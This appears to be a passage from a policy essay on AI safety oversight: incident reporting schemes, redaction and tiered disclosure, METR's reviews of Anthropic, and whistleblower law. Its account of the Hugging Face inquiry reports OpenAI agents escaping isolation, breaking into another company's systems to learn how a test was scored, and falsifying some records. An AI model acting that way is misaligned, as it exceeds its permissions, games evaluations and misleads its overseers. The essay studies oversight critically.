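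INPO's defenders can point to decades without another accident like Three Mile Island, and to research from 1998 that linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But the government also changed its own rules after 1979, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. Membership is also voluntary. Every American electricity company with a nuclear plant belongs, but Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. A company with no operating plant may also see less benefit in the system than one that loses about $10 million in each emergency shutdown.

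### Why report counts do not measure safety

Counts from these schemes are as hard to interpret as Canada's count of laboratory incidents, and for the same reason:

reports = events × share reported

An airline can receive more error reports even as it becomes safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airline has 1,000 errors in a year and its staff report 10% of them, or 100. The next year it has only 800 errors, but staff trust the system more and report 30%, or 240. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a foundation that runs a reporting programme for charter and business flights, shows monthly reports dropping from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests calmer weather, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons.

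The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. NASA received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The mix of reporters can also mislead. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports that NASA received in February 2026 and mechanics sent 3%, but this does not mean that mechanics see few hazards. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports.

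Individual reports are still useful, because one accurate account of a misleading chart is enough to get the chart corrected. But these problems make the value of a whole reporting system hard to prove. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) notes that the airline accident rate has fallen to about a third of its level in the early 1970s, and that the fall coincided with no-fault reporting. But aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved over those decades. NASA calls the number of accidents its own reporting system has prevented "unknowable".

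### Proposals for pathogen laboratories

In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out anthrax samples that its staff wrongly believed they had killed, putting 75 employees at risk of infection. A few weeks later, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government cold room. The White House asked two expert committees for advice, and their 33 recommendations included a voluntary, non-punitive system for reporting incidents and near misses, modelled on NASA's. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) reviewed progress on the recommendations and found that by 2022 nobody had created the system.

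Ritterson and Casagrande had encountered this lack of data themselves when their firm, Gryphon Scientific, assessed the risks of gain-of-function research for the National Institutes of Health. They concluded that human error was the main source of accidents, but found only one set of error measurements taken in biological laboratories. They had to use error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. They could say which experiments were riskier than others, but not how likely an accident was.

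Ritterson and Casagrande proposed a national database of accidents and near misses, so that a laboratory could learn from a failed alarm elsewhere before the same fault caused an infection. Like NASA's, this database could not supply the missing accident probabilities by itself, because researchers would also need to know how many procedures laboratories carry out and how many errors go unreported. Their companion proposal, to study directly how often laboratory workers make mistakes, would help more with estimating those probabilities. They suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and tracking, about a thousandth of the budget of the federal institute for infectious diseases.

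Institutions were reluctant to take part. Some worried about how outside organisations would use the information, especially after a series of critical articles in *USA Today*. Others pointed out that there was no agreed definition of an incident, so a laboratory that reported conscientiously might look more dangerous than other laboratories.

Confidentiality would address the first fear, but it could hide what the public needs to know, such as the infection at Texas A&M that was revealed by a records request. One possible compromise, based on aviation's rule, is to keep near misses confidential but treat an actual infection as an accident, which would remain subject to the existing reporting duties and records laws.

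### The Berlin laboratory scheme

A department of about 100 people at the Charité hospital in Berlin has tried confidential reporting on a small scale. The department studies stroke and other brain conditions. Dirnagl, Przesdzing and colleagues (2016), in *A Laboratory Critical Incident and Error Reporting System for Experimental Biomedicine*, write that they first put printed error forms in the laboratories and got only a few back. Staff said this was because the forms did not guarantee anonymity and people feared punishment.

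The researchers replaced the forms with a web page, available on every computer in the department, that collected no personal information. A reviewer rates the risk of each reported error and deals with urgent ones at once. A group of scientists, students and technicians discusses the reports every month and agrees on a remedy, and the whole department hears the result. After one researcher ruined an experiment by confusing two faintly labelled chemicals, the group introduced coloured labels. Other reports concerned cuts from sharp objects, mixed-up animals and data lost by faulty instruments.

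The department received one or two reports a month between early 2014 and mid-2016. At first, about half the reporters asked the reviewers not to share their account with colleagues. For more than a year before the paper appeared, every reporter agreed to share it. Each report took about 40 minutes of work in total, so even two a month would take only 16 hours a year.

Dirnagl and colleagues are convinced that the system made the laboratory safer, but they designed it, and they acknowledge that its effect is hard to quantify. They had no comparison laboratory and no count of unreported errors. One or two reports a month is low for 100 people, and probably below the department's real number of errors. The contrast with the paper forms is the most useful result, since the same staff reported more once they could do so anonymously. However, reviewers cannot call an anonymous reporter to ask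 what happened, and in a group of 100, the details of an incident may still reveal who was involved.

### Reporting among AI developers

AI companies that disclosed their models' break-ins in 2026 did so in public statements under their own names. Other developers could learn from these statements, but sometimes only late. OpenAI could have used a confidential exchange to tell them in May about the irregular activity it had noticed, and they could have checked whether their own test environments were sealed. United's near miss could have warned TWA in a similar way.

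An aviation-style scheme for AI would protect individual staff. An engineer who misconfigures a test and gives a model internet access, like a pilot who misreads a chart, may be the only person who knows about the mistake. Reports would have to go to a body that cannot punish anyone. California's Office of Emergency Services would be a poor choice, because it may pass what it receives to other parts of government.

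Removing names would also protect AI staff less well than it protects pilots. Many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a technical description of an incident could be enough to identify the company. INPO also has few members, and it handles this problem by keeping its evaluations within the industry. If AI companies did the same, the public would know as little as people living near a nuclear plant do, but without an equivalent of the government inspectors who work at the plant every day. AI companies may also be less willing to share reports, because a near miss can reveal what an unreleased model can do and the other members would be competitors.

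A confidential reporting scheme would need a rule on which events to exclude. If it excluded accidents and crimes, as aviation schemes do, the attack on Hugging Face would probably get no protection, since it involved unauthorised access to another company's systems. A report about an agent that reached the internet and did nothing there would be protected. Developers could then report warning signs in confidence but would still have to answer publicly for harm.

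## What may be withheld, and who checks it

A confidential reporting system hides who made a mistake. Laboratories also withhold research methods, test results and details of their security, often for good reasons. But a laboratory can give the same explanation whether it is protecting the public or itself. Readers can't tell which without seeing the withheld material, so someone who has seen it needs to check the explanation.

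### The case for secrecy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one reason for secrecy in *Information Hazards* (2011). An *information hazard* is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea without details can also be hazardous, because a skilled reader can learn from it what is worth trying. So can drawing attention to a public fact that few people had noticed. A laboratory that fully explains an accident with a modified virus may reveal how it modified the virus. An AI company that reports which of its models gave the most help with a biological weapon tells attackers which one to use.

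The argument for withholding a method is stronger because a laboratory can still publish it later, but can't recall it once others have copied it.

The ferret experiments with H5N1 bird flu showed how hard partial secrecy is to arrange. In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board asked two journals to publish the conclusions without the methods. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because no one had a practical way to send the methods only to people who needed them. The board changed its advice in March, after the researchers revised their papers, and the journals published both papers with their methods.

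A second reason to withhold information is to prevent theft. A description of how a company guards its model weights helps a thief steal them, and the thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards. The public would bear much of the harm, so it shares the company's interest in keeping such details secret.

Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. A developer that had to publish an expensive training method would have less reason to invest in the next one. Staff may stop writing frank internal documents if any of them might become public, as the nuclear industry's peer reviewers feared.

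In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom added that sharing methods could intensify competition and leave less time for safety. For example, a developer a year ahead of its rivals could spend six months on safety and still finish first. If it shared its methods and its lead shrank to a month, it would lose the race by spending those six months, so it may skip the work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a related mathematical model in which the danger grows as competing teams learn more about one another's abilities.

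Bostrom's argument mainly concerns openness about source code, scientific insights and possibly abilities. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was likely to do good, so his argument gives a company little reason to hide a failed safety test or an accident. Some facts belong to both groups and are harder to judge, such as evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research. This evidence is a warning to the public, but competitors may also learn from it how to go faster.

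### Redactions under SB 53 and the law on listed pathogens

Under SB 53, a developer may remove parts of its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers know that something is missing, and an investigator with the power to demand documents could later see what it was. But the developer decides what to remove, and nobody has to approve the decision before publication.

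The law's exemption from public records requests withholds more, covering companies' risk summaries and incident reports as well as the reports that protected employees make to the state. This helps keep an employee's identity secret, but it also prevents journalists from using a records request to learn whether employees had warned the state about a danger before it caused harm.

American law on listed pathogens protects different facts. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 bars federal agencies from releasing, under the Freedom of Information Act, records that show which laboratory holds which agent, where it is, or how it guards its stocks. A list of laboratories with anthrax could help a thief. The statute also covers the notices that laboratories send when an agent escapes or goes missing, but Congress can still obtain all of these records.

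The protection for accident notices is harder to defend, because by the time anyone requests a notice, the accident may be long over and the laboratory's name already public. If Texas A&M had promptly reported its *Brucella* infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the statute would have barred the agency from giving the notice to Edward Hammond, who got his records from the university instead.

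### Telling different readers different amounts

Under *tiered disclosure*, the public sees a summary, and an outside evaluator sees more and reports whether the summary is fair. This aims to keep secrets without asking the public to take the laboratory's word. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for this approach: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

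*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how much a company could reveal after an outsider checks whether it followed its own framework. The company could say nothing, acknowledge that a review took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. The most thorough option combines a public summary with detailed results for selected readers, such as government bodies.

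Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, limiting each person's access, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and had probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

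Researchers not invited by a company can study only its released models, and they can lose even that access. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. For unreleased models, the evaluators a company chooses may be the only outside check.

Under tiered disclosure, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. This is an improvement only if the evaluator sees enough to find mistakes, is allowed to report them publicly, and has little to lose by doing so.

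### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. For the first, in October 2025, METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR again read an unredacted version. It judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

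METR (2026) was more critical in May, finding that one section of Anthropic's February report, on the danger of AI automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for planned changes, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, again came in a private version and a redacted public one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined its claim that models acting against their developer's wishes posed little risk of catastrophe. The reviewers, from METR, tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version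 also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring, and could learn this only from someone who had read the private one.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publishing. A favourable review under such terms would deserve less trust than a critical one, because readers would not know whether the company had blocked critical reviews.

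The two versions also differed in what they disclosed about the speed of research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also gave a central estimate just below two, described as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

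The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out its uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

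METR's separate assessment of the speed-up, published the same day, shows the limits of tiered disclosure. METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Brinsa, METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

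Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Bostrom makes the same argument about races, but a company protecting its lead would also say this, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. The argument is also not a reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator, which does not build models.

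### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees to investigate, along with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, who worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms of their investigation.

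The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice, partly to provide more complete data after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that these agents were often unreliable.

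The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers. About 7% of the records the investigators checked contained small falsifications by the agents.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators had seven specific questions to answer. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore describe how the agents behaved, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have acted on the irregular activity it had noticed in May or whether its repairs would work.

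The day before the first visit, METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigations of such incidents should answer and the access they might need. The Decoder summarised this as a call for independent investigations of root causes. OpenAI itself examined why its safeguards had failed. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked the key findings. METR's investigators did not see that report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims.

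OpenAI could redact any non-public information. For example, it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR concluded that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its findings.

METR's need for companies' cooperation was a greater threat to the inquiry's independence than money, and harder to avoid. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. By August it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR admits that it worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers know about this pressure because METR chose to disclose it, but they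 cannot tell which sentences it changed.

### How METR's terms have varied

Each company negotiates the terms of METR's work, so they differ between projects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could redact information, have it anonymized, or withdraw partway through. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

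The most generous arrangement began in October 2026. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

| Project in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
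|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Non-public information from four companies | Redact it, make it anonymous or withdraw |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | Agents' records and messages from dates that OpenAI set | Redact non-public information |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's private risk report only | Veto or redact, though it did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Anthropic's private report, internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information, but not hide that it had done so |
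| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Nearly what the company's own risk staff see | No veto over the risk analysis |

### SB 813, the White House accord and mandatory audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks* calls it the first state framework for independent assessment of the safety risks of AI systems. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes it as one of two bills that set standards for outside audits and assessments. Common standards could make different evaluators' work comparable and help readers recognise a weak review, but they do not by themselves make a company open its records.

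The federal government relied on promises from leading AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. One of the accord's four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. Anthropic cited the accord two weeks after the signing, when it announced METR's new access.

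*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who support AI whistleblowers, argues that a company under a voluntary system shares what it wants and hides the rest. METR's experience gives this some support. OpenAI chose the dates for the Hugging Face inquiry, and four companies kept the right to leave another project halfway through. A company that expects a bad result can invite a less demanding evaluator or none at all, so the companies that most need checking may be the least likely to volunteer.

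A legal duty would remove much of the pressure that METR described, because an evaluator would no longer need a company's goodwill to keep its access. A law could also let the evaluator or a regulator decide which dates, systems and questions to examine. Companies could still ask for redactions, but a regulator that had seen the full text could settle disputes, and the evaluator could always say what kind of evidence was missing.

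Mandatory audits have drawbacks. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews take up managers' time, weigh more heavily on small companies and can give false reassurance if they are wrong. Staff may also say less when they know an outsider will read it. Once every large developer needs an audit, many will hire firms that charge fees and want to keep their clients, so auditors could come to depend on developers for income instead of access. There are also few capable evaluators, and Singer and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* that California will have to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

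The scope of a mandatory audit matters as much as the requirement to have one. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the company's use of it control the risk well enough. The Illinois audits will be compliance reviews, so the auditors would not have to report a finding like METR's in May, that the evidence did not support the company's conclusion. An effective mandatory audit would have to cover adequacy too, even though two competent auditors might judge it differently.

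### How disclosure and whistleblowing enforce each other

If a company has no legal duty to disclose truthfully, an engineer who knows it has exaggerated its safety may have nothing unlawful to report. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so if a company hides a failed test by publishing a false summary, the engineer can report a violation of the law. The engineer has to show that the summary differs materially from the test record, but not that a disaster is likely.

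Insiders can also weaken a company's defence that it spoke in good faith. Managers who published a summary after an employee warned them in writing that it was wrong will find it hard to claim that they believed it. The employee may also know whether a redaction protects a trade secret, as the company says, or hides an embarrassing result. Because the company must keep the full text for five years, investigators can compare it with the employee's account.

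Evaluators also need insiders, because they usually see only what the company gives them, while an employee may know what is missing. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Staff may be more reluctant to do so after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two days after it signed the accord, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers deny the allegation.

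*Illustration, with invented figures except for the maximum penalty.* Suppose that a large developer can release a model on time only by publishing a false summary of its safety tests. The maximum penalty is $1 million, and there is a 10% chance that the state will discover the falsehood and impose it. The expected cost of lying is

0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

If honesty would delay the release by a month and cost the company $20 million in profit, a 10% chance of the maximum $1 million penalty makes the expected penalty $100,000, or 0.5% of the gain from dishonesty. The smallest companies subject to the full law have revenue of more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so they take in $100,000 in less than two hours. Better detection alone could not close the gap, because even certain discovery would cost only $1 million. At a 10% chance of discovery, the maximum penalty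 would have to be $200 million for the expected penalty to match the gain.

Besides the fine, a company may face further penalties for repeated violations, lawsuits under other laws (like the one California brought against OpenAI), and the loss of customers and staff. These costs could exceed $20 million, but most of them also depend on someone discovering the lie.

The chance of discovery rises with the number of people who know the truth. Suppose that each employee who knows a statement is false has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

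1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

If 50 people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 92%. The real increase would be smaller, because colleagues fear the same managers and may each wait for someone else to speak.

Companies have a good reason to limit who sees dangerous test results, because doing so helps protect against theft. A rule that only ten people may see a result makes a leak less likely, but it also leaves few people able to contradict the published account. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving employees lightly redacted copies of outside reviews under non-disclosure agreements. More staff could then compare the company's public statements with the reviewers' findings, at less risk than publishing the full review. The agreements would have to leave those staff free to report false statements to the authorities.

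## How the law protects people who report danger

Most American employees work *at will*, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing someone for making a protected report, but no single federal law covers everyone. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the general federal statute covering reports of public danger applies only to government staff. Private employees rely on a patchwork of state laws and industry-specific federal laws. These laws seldom prevent a dismissal, but they let the worker bring a claim afterwards, so their value depends on what the worker has to prove.

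### The steps of a retaliation claim

The case of Trevor Murray shows how a claim works. Murray wrote research on bonds backed by commercial mortgages for clients of the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He said the bank's traders pressed him to slant the reports. He complained to his supervisor, and UBS fired him in February 2012.

Murray first had to show that he had made a *protected disclosure*, a report whose content, recipient and manner meet the law's conditions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, even if they turn out to be wrong. They may report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, so Murray's complaint qualified.

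Whistleblowers can lose a legal claim if they report to the wrong person. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a manager who had reported suspected securities violations only inside his company could not use the Dodd-Frank Act's stronger remedies. The Court reasoned that the law protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The worker must also show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report. An anonymous report makes this harder to prove, although it makes retaliation less likely. The employer must then have taken an *adverse action*, such as dismissal, demotion or a threat.

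The hardest thing for a worker to prove is usually that the report caused the adverse action. In many employment cases, the worker has to prove that the employer would not have acted without the complaint. American nuclear, aviation and securities laws require proof only that the report was a contributing factor. Congress adopted this test for nuclear workers in 1992 and for aviation workers in 2000, and it used the aviation rules again in Sarbanes-Oxley. A short gap between report and dismissal can be strong evidence that the two are linked.

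Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024 shows why the wording matters. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that the company told him it had fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a memo he wrote about security. If so, the memo contributed to his dismissal even if he had also broken a rule. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure.

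Once the worker has shown that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. The employer can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the report, but it needs *clear and convincing* evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a company would have dismissed an engineer anyway for poor work. The company would win under the usual standard but lose under the higher one, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing.

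UBS said it had cut Murray's job to save money. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer was hostile. A manager who reluctantly removes a whistleblower because colleagues no longer want to work with her can therefore break the law.

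The last step is the remedy, which can include getting the job back, lost pay and damages. Reaching it can take many years. Murray still had no final judgment in his favour thirteen years after his dismissal, because in February 2025 the appeals court set the verdict aside again, this time over how the judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury.

### Three laws compared

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 added protection for some employees of AI companies who report dangers, even if no law has been broken.

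The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The Senate referred it to the committee that handles labour matters. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Other AI legislation has struggled. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through in September.

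The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

| | California, including SB 53 | Federal bill | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | All employees for violations of law; only those with certain safety duties for other dangers | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, shareholders and people who help them |
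| What they may report | Violations of law; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law; poor responses to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues; other agencies for violations of law | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | The organisation, designated authorities and, in some cases, the public |
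| What the employer must prove | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway | The same | That it had proper grounds, once the worker shows a report and a later detriment |
| Remedies | Damages and court orders; state fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Set by each country, but must include full compensation |

The EU's rule on proof is the most favourable to workers, because they do not have to show that the report contributed to what happened to them. But the Directive operates through the national laws of EU members, so an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco would probably gain little from it.

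### Dangers that break no law

Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether any current law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who warned a government agency, before July 2026, that the company's models might escape a security test and break into other companies' systems. The warning would have described a danger but not necessarily a crime. The example is close to real events. Lau and colleagues relay a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

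SB 53 would help such an employee only in certain circumstances. Any employee could report a breach of the company's safety framework, or a false statement about it, as a violation of law. Without a violation, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk. The harm from the attack on Hugging Face was far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

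In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI calls this casualty threshold unprecedented. New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which can mean serious harm to a single person. A California engineer who believes a model could kill 40 people has no protection under SB 53's danger test, while a New York engineer with the same belief is probably protected. The institute also expects the threshold to discourage people from reporting larger dangers, because nobody can predict how many people a new kind of failure would hurt.

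The danger test in California's AI law is meant to protect employees who warn of a catastrophe before it happens. They need reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but their prediction doesn't have to be accurate. They can also report a broken safety promise long before anyone is hurt. Some critics describe the law as narrower than this. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) concludes that it does not protect people who speak up before harm occurs, except when they predict a catastrophe.

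The federal bill has no casualty threshold. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model, so an employee could report a lapse before a theft injures anyone. Its weakness is that it protects reports of a failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not reports of the danger alone. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that whistleblowers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could cite any token measure as an appropriate response.

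That probably overstates the burden, since the bill also protects an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes the company failed to respond. But someone who discovers an urgent danger and calls a regulator the same afternoon might still lose protection because the company had not yet had time to respond. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which they say appears in no other federal whistleblower law.

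To be protected under the EU Directive, a worker has to report a breach of law. Ignoring a serious risk from one of the most powerful AI models can be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce such risks. The Directive also treats conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

Staff in many American pathogen laboratories are better protected than AI engineers when they report danger. A federal law protects employees of organisations with government grants who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers a technician at a university laboratory with a federal grant, but usually not one at a privately funded laboratory.

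### Contractors and outside evaluators

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors and board members as well as every employee. According to San Francisco Public Press, after amendments in the first week of September 2025, protection for reporting danger covered only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI says a court could read this to include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. An engineer has to guess how a judge would read the law before deciding whether to speak.

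Neither SB 53 nor California's general law covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. A long-term contractor who works for one company might persuade a court that he is an employee. The federal bill would cover independent contractors directly.

Neither law clearly covers people who work for an outside evaluator such as METR. They may see that a company has published only its favourable test results, but they have no employment contract with the company and often no paid contract of any kind. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

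Finance offers a precedent for protecting outside evaluators of AI companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's private contractors, partly because outside accountants and lawyers are well placed to see fraud. Evaluators are similarly placed to see problems at an AI company. But an evaluator may most fear that the developer will stop inviting it back, and a law against retaliatory dismissal and demotion would not address that unless it also counted loss of access as retaliation.

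### What retaliation costs a company

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. The maximum fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, and a hundredth of the maximum penalty for other violations of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the fine will not deter such companies, though a lawsuit by the employee could.

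The employee's own loss may be much larger than a year's salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic engineers was about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in shares. Employees receive, or *vest* in, these shares gradually and can sell them only at certain times. Courts disagree about how to compensate someone for unvested shares.

*Illustration, with invented figures.* Suppose an engineer earns $280,000 a year in salary and another $280,000 in shares, with three years of shares still to vest. After a retaliatory dismissal she is out of work for a year, then finds a job with the same salary but no shares. Her loss is

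$280,000 + (3 × $280,000) = $1,120,000.

Under the federal bill, she would receive double back pay. If the court counted only her salary, she would get $560,000, half of what she lost. If it also counted the shares she would have received that year, she would get $1,120,000, which would cover her loss in full. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention shares explicitly so that employees know whether shares count before they decide whether to report.

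Money cannot make up for everything a worker may lose by being fired. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal can force a whole family to leave the country. The bill does not mention immigration status. Workers also need protection quickly, and SB 53 lets a court order an employer to stop retaliating while the case continues.

Under the federal bill, an employee could also miss the first deadline by relying on a later one. The bill allows at least three years for some lawsuits, but the employee must first complain to the Department of Labor within 90 days, the deadline set by the aviation law's procedures.

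### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also keep people quiet by contract. A *confidentiality agreement* forbids someone to reveal private information. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism, even if it is true and based on public facts.

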